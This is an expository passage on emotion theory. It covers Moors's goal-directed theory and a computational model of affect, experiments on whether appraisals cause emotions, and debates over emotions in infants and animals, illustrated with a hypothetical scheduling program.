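Colombetti instead ties affectivity to the living organism as a whole, and so extends it even to organisms without a nervous system, according to Metapsychology's review of her book *The Feeling Body*. On that view, a bacterium could have affectivity, but adding feedback loops to the scheduling program would not give it any.

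A componential theorist need not require a system to be alive, but must still decide whether what passes around the feedback loop is an appraisal. The program uses the same importance value, 0.9, in every round, so feedback leaves it doubtful whether that number expresses a concern.

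## Moors's goal-directed theory: affect without a separate appraisal stage

In 2013 Moors still held, with Scherer, that appraisal values shape a person's action tendencies, bodily responses and feelings. In the preface to *Demystifying Emotions* (2022), she explains why she changed her mind. Her own laboratory had repeatedly failed to confirm that appraisals influence action tendencies as appraisal theories predict, especially when experimenters manipulated the appraisals and did not rely on self-reports of action tendencies. Other sceptics' objections also influenced her, as did research on motivation, action and learning that emotion theorists seldom used.

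Moors's replacement, the goal-directed theory, explains behaviour and feelings by people's goals and the ways they see of reaching them. It has no stage at which a pattern of appraisal values forms and then determines the response.

### Evaluating responses as well as events

Moors (2017), *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, presents an early version of the theory, which distinguishes two mechanisms that can cause behaviour. A stimulus-driven mechanism links features of an event to a particular response, for example an offence to an attack. A goal-directed mechanism estimates what the available actions would achieve. Moors puts appraisal theories, including her own earlier one, in the stimulus-driven group. In these theories, a person evaluates the event, often in abstract terms such as control, but the resulting pattern is then linked to a fixed action tendency.

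Moors illustrates the difference with an encounter between two street fighters. One sees that she is stronger, and the other notices an escape route. Both may appraise the encounter as unexpected, incongruent with their goals, caused by someone else and easy to control. An appraisal theory that links high control to fighting predicts that both will at first be ready to fight. The goal-directed theory predicts that the fighter who noticed the escape route will be ready to flee, because fleeing is her best option.

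An appraisal theorist could add a variable for whether an opponent is "to be fled from". Moors accepts that any result of weighing actions can be redescribed this way, as a feature of the event, but points out that no existing list of appraisal variables includes such features. A theorist who added such a variable for every possible action would have adopted most of her theory.

Other theories usually treat the weighing of consequences as a later correction to an emotional impulse, whereas Moors thinks it normally produces the impulse. She argues that this can happen quickly enough for someone to jump out of the way of a car, because a person can retrieve a stored estimate of what an action achieves without calculating it afresh. She proposed testing the theory by measuring people's earliest action tendencies, for instance with reaction times, to see whether these tendencies follow appraisals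 or the usefulness of particular actions. As of 2017, few studies had compared the two explanations directly.

### The goal-directed cycle

In her reply to critics of that article, *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, Moors gives the example of a colleague's insult. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The person compares the event with a goal. The insult conflicts with her goal of being respected at work. Without such a discrepancy, the cycle would stop here.
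2. The discrepancy activates a second goal, which is to reduce it.
3. She chooses a strategy. She can act to change the situation, give up the goal of being respected at work, or reinterpret the insult as a desperate cry for attention. Moors calls these assimilation, accommodation and immunization.
4. If she decides to act, she compares actions by their expected utility, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by the chance that the action will bring it about. If respect is worth 10 to her, and she gives shouting a 20 per cent chance of restoring it and a joke 50 per cent, their utilities are 2 and 5. The joke wins and becomes her action tendency.
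5. She acts and compares the result with what she wanted and expected. Any remaining discrepancy starts another cycle, and if the joke falls flat, she can lower her estimate of what jokes achieve.

These steps need not be conscious. People also run several cycles at once, which Moors uses to explain emotional behaviour that looks irrational. Someone who shouts at a friend may damage the friendship but protect her own status, which may matter more to her at that moment even if she would not admit it.

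Theorists could use this explanation too easily, because they can nearly always think of a hidden goal that an outburst might serve. Moors's distinction between the two mechanisms provides a check, since a goal-directed response should change when its effects change, whereas a stimulus-driven one does not. If the person keeps shouting when it plainly lowers her status too, status was probably not the reason.

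### What becomes of "emotion"

On Moors's theory, what people call emotions are mostly goal-directed cycles in which a highly valued goal is at stake. Losing a friend sets off the same steps as dropping the soap in the shower. *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026) presents her case that these cycles can account for the typical properties of emotions, including their urgency and apparent irrationality.

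Moors therefore doubts that emotion is a useful scientific category, though she does not deny that people grieve or panic. In 2017 she compared it to air, which Aristotle considered a basic material. Air turned out to be a mixture, so scientists studied its components instead, whereas they kept water as a category because it has a single chemical structure. She thinks "emotion" picks out roughly the episodes that ordinary speakers have in mind, but that these share no mechanism that other episodes lack. If she is right, studying one of them would teach scientists little about the rest beyond what is also true of ordinary goal pursuit.

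If Moors is right, scientists have no reason to settle whether appraisal is a cause or a part of emotion. In *Demystifying Emotions* she takes no position on which components belong to an emotion. But appraisal in the broad sense remains part of her explanation of action tendencies and feelings. She says detecting a discrepancy corresponds exactly to appraising goal congruence and goal relevance. Stussi, Gaudré and Sander stress this overlap in *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes in Explaining the Effects of Emotion*, but agree that she shifts the emphasis from evaluating events to evaluating responses. Moors was content to have her theory called either an elaboration of appraisal theory or a departure from it.

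Several philosophers resist Moors's scepticism about emotion as a category. Pacherie distinguishes two kinds of goal-directed process and asks whether the sceptical conclusion follows. Scarantino argues in *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) that emotions are not goal-directed cycles. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the counterexamples Moors answers in her reply include people whom emotion leaves unable to decide. Her theory allows for inaction when someone can find no promising action, but it is harder to explain why a person would freeze beside an open door, when escape is possible.

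Recalcitrant emotions are a further problem. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) accepts that emotional episodes involve decision-making, but argues that the irrationality of recalcitrant emotions requires a second kind of mechanism. Moors holds that merely imagining a bad outcome can start a cycle, because people treat their estimates as true unless they have evidence to the contrary. This explains why a film can frighten someone, but it explains less well why a passenger who knows the accident statistics is still afraid of flying, since she has evidence to the contrary.

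### A program that throws a die

*A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) turns the theory into a program. Moors is one of the four authors, who describe the program as the first implementation of the theory. It calculates affect, by which they mean how positive or negative a state is, from two terms.

The first term comes from detecting a discrepancy. Let *D* be the distance between the present state and the goal, and *v* the value of the goal:

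- If *D* = 0, the discrepancy term is *v*.
- If *D* > 0, the discrepancy term is −*v* × *D*.

The second term, the action term, comes from selecting an action. An action's utility is *p* × *v*, where *p* is the expected chance that the action will reach the goal. The action term is the highest utility among the available actions. Total affect is the sum of the two terms.

In the dice task, the agent wants to throw a six. The goal has a target score of 5 and a value of 1. In the binary version, every state except a six scores 0:

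- At the start, the agent has no action that could bring about a six. Its total is −1 × 5 = −5.
- Once it can throw, it has a one-in-six chance of success. Its total rises to −5 + 1/6 ≈ −4.83.
- If it throws a six, the discrepancy disappears and the total is +1.
- If it throws anything else, the total is −5.

In the gradual version, the faces score from 0 to 5, so a near miss is less bad than a distant one. A five gives −1, while a one still gives −5.

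Hilpert and colleagues call the rise from −5 to −4.83 an anticipatory "lift". It is small partly because of the units. If a six scored 1 instead of 5, the total would rise from −1 to −0.83, and the prospect of throwing would count for five times as much relative to the discrepancy. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that the unscaled discrepancy dominates their results. The model also gives a six the same +1 however unlikely it was, though people are often more pleased by an unexpected success.

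### The corridor

In the second task, the agent walks along a corridor towards a goal that again has a target score of 5 and a value of 1. Each step has a 0.9 chance of taking it forward and a 0.1 chance of dropping it into a trap. An accurate agent accounts for the trap by multiplying the chances of the remaining steps, so it expects to succeed with a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 with five steps to go and 0.9 with one step to go. An oblivious agent leaves the trap out of its calculation and always expects to succeed.

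In the binary version, the agent's score stays at 0 until it reaches the goal. In the gradual version, the score rises with each step, and the trap scores −3, which is 8 away from the target. The formulas give these totals:

| Version | Five steps from goal | One step from goal | In the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, oblivious | −4.00 | −4.00 | −5 |
| Binary, accurate | −4.41 | −4.10 | −5 |
| Gradual, oblivious | −4.00 | 0.00 | −8 |
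| Gradual, accurate | −4.41 | −0.10 | −8 |

In the binary version, the affect of an agent that doesn't know about the trap stays flat because the agent perceives no progress and no risk. If the agent knows about the trap, its affect improves slightly as fewer dangerous steps remain. In the gradual version, affect climbs much faster because the agent also perceives that it is getting closer to the goal. Total affect is higher at every step before the goal if the agent doesn't know about the trap.

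Falling into the trap reduces the action term to zero in every version, and in the gradual version the discrepancy also grows, which the paper describes as a "crash". The paper interprets the change in the discrepancy term as loss and that in the action term as disappointment. For an accurate agent one step from the goal, the action term falls by 0.9. Reisenzein's formula gives the same value for disappointment at an outcome with that probability and value.

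### What the simulations establish

In the simulations, two simple terms can produce a rise in affect before success and a fall after failure, without a component designed to represent anticipation. But the rise follows from the decision to add a positive term whenever an action might succeed. Anyone could predict it from the formulas without running the program, so it does not show that people's feelings follow the same course.

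Nor do these tasks test how affect arises from choosing between actions, because the agent never has more than one action available. It also cannot change its goal or reinterpret its situation. Hilpert and colleagues restrict the model further:

- The agent has a single goal and is always certain which state it is in.
- It responds only to actual events, not to anticipated ones.
- It does not learn, and its affect does not carry over from one moment to the next.
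- The theory does not specify how to measure discrepancies or combine the terms, so the authors chose subtraction and addition for simplicity.

They have not yet compared the results with human data, but they plan to test whether the model's curves match people's reports or physiological responses. They kept the tasks simple so that people could perform them too. The comparison could count against the model, for example if people became more anxious with each step towards the end of the corridor.

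### How a program pursues its goals

The scheduling program could choose between two ways of saving the delivery instead of looking up "fear" in a table. If using another server gives a 0.4 chance of sending the file on time and waiting for a repair gives a 0.3 chance, multiplying each by the delivery's value of 0.9 gives utilities of 0.36 and 0.27, so the program uses the other server. If an unsent file counts as a discrepancy of 1, the discrepancy term is −0.9 and total affect is −0.9 + 0.36 = −0.54.

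This number is the same as the one in the original record except for its sign, but the program now calculates it from estimates that also determine what it does. If the theory is right, we should therefore look for something like affect in how a program pursues its goals, whether or not it has an appraisal module. Even an elaborate module would be irrelevant if nothing used its output.

Moors's account of goals weakens one reason for doubting that a value typed in by a designer can express a concern, though the doubt remains. She regards people's most basic goals as innate and their other goals as means to these. People did not choose their basic goals either, so not having chosen its goal does not by itself disqualify the program. A critic would need to point to some other difference, such as that nothing happens to the program if the file arrives late.

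The theory also makes it easy for a machine to have the ingredients of affect. A satellite navigation system compares a car's position with its destination and selects the route with the best prospects. A programmer could add up the two terms at every junction, and the total would fall when the driver missed a turn. Deleting the total would not change the directions, because the system uses only the separate distances and estimates to choose a route. The total in the dice and corridor tasks likewise does not affect what the agent does.

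Hilpert and colleagues define affect as the positive or negative aspect of subjective experience. Their agent has a number with a direction and an intensity, but they present no evidence that it has any experience. Moors also distinguishes representations from feelings in her own theory, where a feeling requires a representation's content to become conscious. In 2017 she favoured the idea that this happens when the representation becomes strong and stable enough, but the implementation includes no such threshold. The agent could have no feelings even if its curves matched people's reports exactly, because that match would be evidence about what determines human feelings.

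## Experiments on whether appraisals precede or follow emotions

Moors gave up her earlier appraisal theory partly because experiments in her own laboratory failed to support it, but other researchers have had more success. In most of their experiments, they change how people evaluate an event and then measure what those people feel or how their bodies respond. In the rest, they first make people angry or sad and then test whether this changes how they evaluate something else.

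### One event, different appraisals

The best-known early experiment changed how people interpreted an event while keeping the event itself the same. In 1964 Joseph Speisman, Lazarus and two colleagues showed viewers a film of a painful initiation rite with different soundtracks. One commentary emphasized the pain, another denied that the rite was harmful, and a third described it with scientific detachment. Viewers who heard the denial or the detached description showed less stress, as measured by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

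Lazarus's group then found that a reassuring commentary worked even better when it came before the film, reducing both reported stress and its bodily signs. But viewers who were inclined to deny threats reported less distress than others while showing more bodily signs of it, so a judgment of how afraid they were depends on which measure one trusts.

*The self control of emotional reactions to stressful film* (1972) describes these studies as altering people's appraisal of the film, but considers them a limited model of emotional control in real life, partly because most such research looked only at how people reduce painful emotions. More fundamentally, the soundtracks may not have worked by changing appraisals. A voice that dwells on pain may upset listeners whatever they conclude about the rite. Parkinson accepts that such manipulations cause emotional changes, but thinks it is debatable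 whether appraisal is always the "active ingredient".

The psychologist Roland Neumann avoided this difficulty in *The Causal Influences of Attributions on Emotions* (2000) by manipulating a habit of thought. Some participants practised attributing neutral events to themselves, and others to another person. All of them then experienced an unpleasant event whose cause was unclear. Those who had practised attributing events to themselves tended to react with guilt, while the others tended to react with anger. The unpleasant event was the same for everyone and the practice had involved nothing unpleasant, so the tone of the material cannot easily explain the difference. The practice may still have done more than shift attributions. For example, thinking about oneself for several minutes might make guilt more likely in some other way.

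Earlier support for appraisal theories came mostly from correlations or from simulations, such as one of Ira Roseman's experiments, in which 120 college students read brief stories and judged what the characters would feel. To study emotions that people actually had, Roseman and Andreas Evdokas manipulated two appraisals of events that affected the participants themselves in *Appraisals cause experienced emotions* (2004): whether the event bore on getting something pleasant or avoiding something painful, and whether the outcome was certain. Events that served the goal of getting something pleasant produced joy, or hope if they were uncertain. Events that served the goal of avoiding pain produced relief if they were certain to occur.

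These results support only some of the effects that Roseman and Evdokas predicted, so the title somewhat overstates the findings. The results also fit Reisenzein's theory, in which hope differs from happiness in the strength of a belief. The experiment is good evidence that what people want and how certain they are affect which pleasant emotion they feel. It does not show whether people also evaluated the event as good for them, the point on which Reisenzein disagreed with Lazarus.

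Matthias Siemer, Iris Mauss and James Gross (2007) put all their participants through the same laboratory situation. People reacted with different emotions, and their appraisals predicted how strong each emotion was. Those with similar emotions had made similar appraisals. The study closely fits the central claim of appraisal theory because the situation did not vary. But the researchers measured appraisals without changing them, so a participant who blamed the experimenter might have done so because she was already angry.

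### Effects on the heart, face and voice

Scherer expects each appraisal to change the body and the face as well as the feeling. Scherer and Moors review experiments that test this, and some of the clearest results come from simple stimuli. Sylvain Delplanque and colleagues had people smell pleasant and unpleasant odours, some of them unfamiliar. Unfamiliar odours slowed the heart, while unpleasant ones sped it up and activated the muscle that draws the brows together. The effects of novelty appeared before those of unpleasantness, as Scherer's theory predicts.

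Computer games let experimenters manipulate goals as well as sensations. Carien van Reekum and colleagues varied whether events in a game helped or hindered the player and whether the events were pleasant in themselves. Helpful and obstructive events had different effects on heart activity, skin conductance and finger temperature, whereas pleasantness had comparatively little effect on the body. In a different task, Tom Johnstone and colleagues had people win or lose points at two levels of difficulty. People spoke at a higher pitch after losses than after gains, but only when the task was difficult. Difficulty presumably affected how much control people thought they had, so this is some evidence that appraisals of control alter the effect of setbacks.

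Kornelia Gentsch and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of players' facial muscles, which can reveal movements too slight to see. Winning or losing began to affect the muscles about 600 milliseconds after players received feedback, and control began to affect them at about 800 milliseconds. This order agrees with Scherer's sequence of checks. The difference in muscle activity between winning and losing was greater when control was high.

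Bodily effects of this kind are more consistent than those found in searches for a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion. Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 articles that together measured 36 heart, skin and breathing variables. Only heart rate and breathing rate showed stable effects, and these mostly distinguished agitated emotions such as anger, fear and joy from quieter ones such as sadness. Theories in which appraisal first selects an emotion, and the emotion then prepares the body through a fixed programme, predict clearer patterns than Kreibig found. Scherer's theory predicts more variety, because two episodes of fear can involve different appraisals. But weak patterns can also result from poor methods or from studies that induced weak emotions.

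The evidence about action is more mixed. Scherer and Moors describe experiments on whether people try harder to repair a harm if they caused it. In a laboratory study, people who had given someone electric shocks were more willing to agree to an unrelated request than people who had only watched. In a field study, those who had caused a harm helped less than those who had seen it happen, and were more inclined to avoid the situation. Ellen Bossuyt, Moors and their colleagues found that causing a bad event in a computer game made players feel more regret but did not make them readier to repair the damage. A follow-up study in which people recalled past events suggested that control was what mattered, and that earlier studies had confused it with agency. Someone who breaks a vase usually could have avoided breaking it, so varying who is responsible in an experiment may also vary how much control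 people think they had.

Results about control also conflict. People who have little control over unpleasant events often become passive, but Edward Donnerstein and David Wilson found that people doing mathematics in loud noise were more aggressive when they could not control the noise. To reconcile these findings, Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm suggested that people fight back while they still expect to regain control, and become passive only after repeated failures. This is plausible, but unless researchers also measure what people expect, it can fit either outcome.

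Most appraisal theories claim that appraisals combine in their effects, which is a stronger claim than that single appraisals have effects. Meuleman and colleagues give the example of coffee spilled on a friend, which may produce guilt if you spilled it and anger if the waiter did. Some experiments have found combined effects. In one, reported anger depended jointly on relevance, goal congruence and control. But in many experiments, most tests for combined effects found none. Van Reekum's group, for instance, found no combined effect of pleasantness and goal congruence on any of five reported feelings, four bodily measures and two measures of muscle activity.

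One reason may be that full tests are impractical. Testing every combination of six appraisal variables takes 2⁶ = 64 conditions if each variable has two values, and 3⁶ = 729 if each has three. Researchers have therefore tested only small parts of the proposed patterns. The evidence that an obstructed goal affects the face is much stronger than the evidence that a complete pattern of appraisals produces fear and no other emotion.

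### Anger that comes before blame

In 1993 Dacher Keltner, Ellsworth and Kari Edwards reversed the usual experiment by making people angry or sad and then asking them to judge the causes of other events. Angry participants were more inclined to hold people responsible, and sad participants to hold the situation responsible.

One objection is that anything that makes people angry is also likely to make them think about someone who is to blame, and that thought, rather than the anger, might have influenced their next judgment. Keltner and his colleagues tested this. Thinking about human or situational causes without emotion did not change people's later judgments, but inducing anger or sadness without explicitly mentioning a cause did. This makes the objection less likely to be right. It doesn't completely separate anger from appraisal, because participants could have blamed someone without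 being prompted.

Ask and Pina, in *On Being Angry and Punitive*, found a similar effect on judgments of crime. Angry, sad or neutral participants read about an act that might or might not have been criminal. Compared with neutral participants, angry ones judged the act to be more intentional and thought the perpetrator had more control over what happened. Anger about the morning's traffic could therefore lead a juror to judge a defendant more harshly.

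In these experiments, people evaluated a different event from the one that had upset them. Suppose a man comes home furious with his landlord and accuses his wife of losing the keys. His anger came before he blamed his wife, but he may still have blamed his landlord before he became angry. The findings are therefore compatible with the claim that appraisal caused the original anger, but they show that an association between blame and anger, measured at one time, could arise because blame causes anger or because anger causes blame. Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, allow for this by writing that people's emotions "usually" arise from how they perceive their circumstances.

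### Anger without blame

Lazarus thought anger required someone to blame. In *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues (2003) tested whether any single component that theorists associate with anger is necessary or sufficient for it. In their first study, 110 Belgian secondary-school pupils each recalled three unpleasant situations. Each pupil received one of eight questionnaires, which asked for situations in which one of four components was either present or absent. The components were someone else being accountable for what happened, frustration, someone claiming a thing he had no right to, and wanting to do something about the situation. The pupils then rated how strongly they had felt each of 16 negative emotions, from 0 to 3. The study produced 305 usable descriptions.

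To measure how close a component comes to being necessary, they compared how often it occurs in angry situations with how often it occurs overall. If *P*(*C*) is the probability of the component in all situations and *P*(*C* | *A*) its probability in angry ones, the index is

(*P*(*C* | *A*) − *P*(*C*)) / (1 − *P*(*C*)).

Suppose people recall 100 situations. They blame someone else in 50 and are angry in 50, and 35 situations involve both. Blame then has a probability of 0.5 overall and 0.7 in angry situations, so the necessity index is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If blame were necessary for anger, all 50 angry situations would involve it and the index would be 1. An index of 0 would mean that blame was no more common in angry situations than in others. The sufficiency index swaps the roles of anger and blame, and here it is also 0.4.

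In the first study, the indices were generally no higher than 0.4. One participant was angry when her friends and nephews quarrelled with her former boyfriend at a party, although she did not describe herself as frustrated. Another was embarrassed rather than angry when her best friend bullied members of their sports team, although the friend was clearly accountable.

The second study corrected some weaknesses of the first, such as the word "frustrated", which may itself name an emotion. A hundred university students described 300 situations and named their emotions in their own words before they saw a list. They mentioned anger in 55 per cent of the situations. Anger was associated with holding someone else responsible, with unfairness and with wanting to express opposition, but not with control. Again, no component was necessary or sufficient for anger.

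These results are a serious problem for the claim that anger always involves blame, whether as a cause or as a part. They are less of a problem for the claim that a complete pattern of appraisals is sufficient for anger. The bullying friend was accountable, but the participant may not have regarded the bullying as an offence against herself. As Kuppens and colleagues acknowledge, most theorists never thought that a single component was enough.

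In the analysis they report for the second study, Kuppens and colleagues treated a component as absent if it was rated 0 or 1, so a person who blamed someone slightly counted as not blaming anyone. Other cut-off points did not change the conclusion. Errors in the ratings would also lower the indices, but the researchers think the values are too far below 1 for this to be the whole explanation.

They also noticed that nobody in the second study reported anger when all five components were absent. Anger may therefore require at least one of them, but no particular one, which would be a looser relation than Lazarus proposed. However, the five components are broad and everyone was describing an unpleasant situation. If very few situations lacked all five, it is not surprising that none of them involved anger.

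People may also differ in which appraisals accompany their emotions. One person may become angry only if someone is responsible, while another may get angry at the rain. Parkinson cites a diary study by John Nezlek and colleagues in which thirty-three people recorded six emotions, and the appraisals that Smith and Lazarus associated with them, nine times a day for two weeks. The appraisals were more strongly related to their predicted emotions than to the others, but they were often related to other emotions too, and the strength of the relations varied somewhat from person to person. The study is small, and nine entries a day are too far apart to show whether blame or anger came first in a particular quarrel.

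### Reports of emotion and beliefs about emotion

Much of what psychologists know about appraisal comes from asking people about their experiences. *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined the results of 251 reports and left out another 420 that did not give enough statistics. Many of the studies measured appraisals and emotions with rating scales, often written by the researchers themselves. Samples ranged from a few dozen people to several thousand. A review of this size can estimate how strongly reported appraisals and emotions are associated. But if most of the studies share a bias, averaging won't remove it, and the omitted reports might have changed the estimates.

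Parkinson thinks people's beliefs about emotions may bias their reports of appraisals. People know that anger usually goes with blame and fear with danger. Suppose a woman remembers being angry with her brother last month but has forgotten what she was thinking. When asked on a questionnaire whether she held someone else responsible, she may infer from her anger that she did. Her answer would then match appraisal theory even if she never made that judgment. With enough participants like her, a researcher could find a strong correlation between blame and anger that reflected only what people believe about anger.

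Recall studies are especially open to this criticism. Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, asked people to remember unpleasant experiences that involved particular appraisals, and then to describe their appraisals and emotions. Parkinson adds that people tend to give psychologists examples in which their emotion was reasonable. A man is more likely to describe his anger at a colleague who lied about him than his anger at a printer. The expected appraisals will be more common in such examples than in people's emotional lives as a whole. Parkinson found that these appraisals are less common when researchers ask specifically for unreasonable anger or guilt.

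Appraisal theorists can reply that people sometimes fail to notice their appraisals. This would explain reports that contradict the theory, but it gives no more reason to trust the reports that support it. A better reply is that shared beliefs about anger may be accurate, since people have seen a lot of anger and could have learned from it that anger goes with blame. This is reasonable, but if people answer questionnaires from these beliefs, their answers provide no independent evidence that the beliefs are true.

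Experiments help more. Scherer and Moors point out that researchers can manipulate appraisals without drawing attention to them, as long as they don't ask participants to imagine or recall emotional events. Someone trying to win a game has less reason to consult her beliefs about what losers feel. Such beliefs are also less likely to explain bodily measures. Few people have any opinion about how losing points affects the temperature of their fingers, and fewer still could adjust it to suit the experimenter. Parkinson's criticism is therefore strongest against studies that compare one rating with another, and weak against those that find effects on skin conductance or on muscle activity too slight to see.

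Reaction times provide another test, but the results are ambiguous. When people read descriptions of situations, they judge which emotion fits faster than they judge the appraisals. One might expect the reverse if they worked out the emotion by first considering who was responsible and what could be done. Siemer and Reisenzein answered that practice has made the appraisal step automatic. Similarly, a fluent reader recognizes a word faster than she can name its third letter, although she must have taken in the letters. Parkinson also notes that inferring an emotion from a description may differ from having one.

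### Measuring an appraisal

Even if participants were unbiased, researchers would still face the difficulty Moors raised about inferring appraisal from responses that many theorists count as parts of the emotion. A psychologist who infers from a woman's frown that she has appraised an event as bad cannot then use the same frown as evidence that the appraisal produced an emotion.

Scherer and Moors set out the available methods. Researchers can measure a heartbeat directly, with an instrument whose reading others can check. They can measure an appraisal only by asking about it or by inferring it from something else, such as reaction times. In one common task, people move a lever towards or away from themselves in response to pleasant and unpleasant stimuli. They are usually quicker to approach pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones than to do the opposite. The difference in speed may arise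 because they have evaluated the stimulus, or because the stimulus has made them ready to approach or avoid it. Psychologists use the same kind of task to measure these action tendencies. A third explanation is that "pleasant" and "approach" have similar meanings, which makes them easier to combine.

The facial experiments by Gentsch's group have the same limitation. Their times of 600 and 800 milliseconds are when muscles responded, and the order of the appraisals is inferred from them. People may have assessed their goals first and their control second, or they may have assessed both at once, with control taking longer to affect the face. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know when each appraisal happened without relying on the muscles.

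Experimenters can partly avoid the problem by manipulating the conditions of appraisal. If they randomly assign people to an easy or a difficult task, and losing raises the pitch of their voices only on the difficult one, then difficulty caused the difference. But they still have to assume that difficulty affected pitch through an appraisal of control. They can check this by asking participants how much control they had, but then they are relying on self-report again. Moors's priming experiments show that stimuli relevant to a person's goals can affect her responses quickly and unintentionally. She may have rapidly compared the stimulus with her goals when it appeared, or she may have attached a value to it earlier, when she adopted the goal, and made no comparison.

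How much the measurement problem matters depends on which theory a researcher wants to test. If appraisal is a cause distinct from emotion, the researcher needs a sign of appraisal that is not also a sign of emotion. On the componential reading, the researcher only needs to measure appraisal separately from the other components, since all of them are part of the emotional episode. On the judgment-identity reading, no measure of the judgment could be independent of the emotion, because the two are the same thing. If the right kind of blame is anger, accurate questionnaires about the two should agree completely. Kuppens and colleagues found much weaker agreement. Solomon or Nussbaum could answer that the questionnaire did not ask about the right judgment, since they think anger requires much more than the belief that "someone else is responsible".

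### What a manipulation can establish

Together, the experiments give good reason to think that how people evaluate events affects what they feel and how their bodies react. This counts against the view that appraisal is only a part of emotion and doesn't influence the other parts. Clore and Ortony's view is harder to refute, because they can say that the experimenters changed the situation and people's feelings changed to match it, without any separate values for agency or control in between.

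The experiments do not show that appraisal is the only cause of emotion. Parkinson lists influences that seem to bypass appraisal, at least as Moors defines it. A sudden noise sets off bodily responses by reflex, exertion speeds up metabolism, and people mimic each other's facial movements. Expressions also depend on the effect people expect them to have on others, even after researchers control for differences in appraisal. Each of these influences can produce part of an emotional episode, but it is less clear that any could produce a whole one.

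A successful manipulation also does not show that appraisal always comes first. Parkinson describes several possible orders. A person may think over a remark, realize that it was an insult and then become angry. Her sense of the insult may instead grow along with her anger as the conversation continues. Or a tired man may tug at a jammed drawer until his jaw is clenched and his face is red, and only then decide that his flatmate must have broken it. He might also stay in that state without blaming anyone. An experimenter who induces blame and observes anger has shown that the first order can occur. Researchers would have to follow emotions as they arise in ordinary life to find out how common it is, with measures fast enough to tell whether the blame came before bodily changes such as the clenched jaw.

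Faster and more direct measures would still not determine whether appraisal lies outside the emotion or inside it. In the extended scheduling program, where the appraisal controls the queue and the use of memory, the question remains even though an engineer can do everything to the program that psychologists would like to do to people. She can read its appraisal directly instead of inferring it from a response. She can also change the appraisal precisely. If she lowers the importance of the delivery from 0.9 to 0.1, the delivery moves down the queue and the program releases the memory it had taken from other jobs. A log would show that the appraisal changed first. The program also has no beliefs about emotions that could distort the result.

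The engineer would know exactly which changes the appraisal caused and when. But she could not use the log to decide whether "fear" should refer only to the changes in the queue and memory or also to the appraisal. She also could not tell from the log whether the program is capable of fear at all.

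## Infants, animals and how much cognition an emotion needs

Most of the people in those experiments could follow instructions and say whom they blamed. Six-month-old babies and sheep can't, but few people doubt that they can be frightened. If every emotion involves an evaluation, babies and sheep must be able to evaluate things. Theorists disagree about how much thought that takes.

The difficulty comes from four claims, each of which is plausible:

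1. Every emotion requires an evaluative judgment.
2. Evaluative judgments require concepts or language.
3. Infants and many animals have neither the necessary concepts nor language.
4. Infants and many animals have emotions.

The first three claims imply that infants and these animals have no emotions. This contradicts the fourth, so at least one of the four is false.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Scarantino (2010), in *Insights and Blindspots of the Cognitivist Theory of Emotions*, explains that the ancient Stoics thought only adults could judge, because they held that judging takes reason and that people acquire reason at fourteen. They also identified emotions with judgments, so they had to give up claim 4. Some modern philosophers come close to this. According to Deigh (1994), in *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions*, Ronald de Sousa called the reactions of creatures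 without reason "mere responses", and Robert Gordon set animal fear aside as a "flight-arousal syndrome" that his analysis did not cover. Patricia Greenspan attributes an evaluation to her cat when it is angry with another cat, and Wayne Davis attributes one to a mouse frightened by a loud noise. On Deigh's reading, Greenspan and Davis must reject claim 3, and he objects that neither explains how the animal acquired the concept involved. Solomon and Nussbaum reject claim 2, and Deigh rejects claim 1.

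### Sensing danger without a concept of it

Deigh accepts that emotions are usually about something, but he denies that this requires a creature to believe anything. A cat can stare at a visitor without believing that the visitor is visible, and a dog can relish a bone without believing it is pleasing.

Deigh argues that an antelope can flee from a lion without having a concept of danger, because detecting a property is different from having a concept of it. Many people can hear that a note is sharp without knowing what a half step is. As he uses the word, having a concept means being able to apply it to things within a larger system of thoughts. He also doubts that the antelope detects danger. It runs from a lion but would probably ignore a live grenade, so it seems sensitive only to the particular sights, sounds and smells that evolution and experience have made alarming.

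Deigh finds the same kind of fear in adults. A walker who looks over a cliff may be afraid even though he knows he cannot fall. Deigh thinks the drop is scary to him without seeming dangerous, because something can be scary just from how it looks, whereas we have to infer that it is dangerous.

The grenade example shows that the antelope has no general idea of danger, but its fear may still represent danger. On Prinz's account, a state that responds only to lion-like shapes can still have the function of indicating danger. Deigh's argument is therefore more damaging to Nussbaum's original theory, which requires beliefs about harm, than to theories in which an evaluation needs no concepts.

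A defender of claim 1 could restrict it to adult humans, who have many beliefs. Deigh agrees that beliefs accompany almost everything adults feel, but he denies that this makes them an essential part of every emotion. We can understand a man's fear at the edge of a cliff whatever he believes, although we would need to know his beliefs about finance to understand his fear of a falling stock market.

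Deigh thinks that judgment enters emotion through upbringing. A small child is afraid of a large dog because it looks and sounds scary. Her parents tell her that it won't hurt her, and she gradually learns to fear what is harmful instead of what is merely scary. Deigh builds on this idea in later essays, where he holds that human emotions contain no evaluative thought at first and acquire it through education. If he is right, claim 1 is true of resentment, which includes the thought that one has been treated unjustly, but false of a baby's fear.

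### How far "judgment" can stretch

Nussbaum follows the Stoics in treating judgment as assent, but she did not want this view to rule out emotions in animals. In a passage that Scarantino quotes, she allows that children and animals judge whenever they "accept a way the world seems as the way it is", even if they have little ability to withhold assent.

This makes it hard to say what accepting an appearance adds to having one. The astronomer can reject the appearance that the sun is small, but in a creature that could never reject an appearance, every frightening one would automatically count as a judgment. A newborn baby is probably such a creature. Some animals may be able to reject appearances, since a dog that shies away from a plastic bag, then sniffs it and walks on, has apparently given up its first impression.

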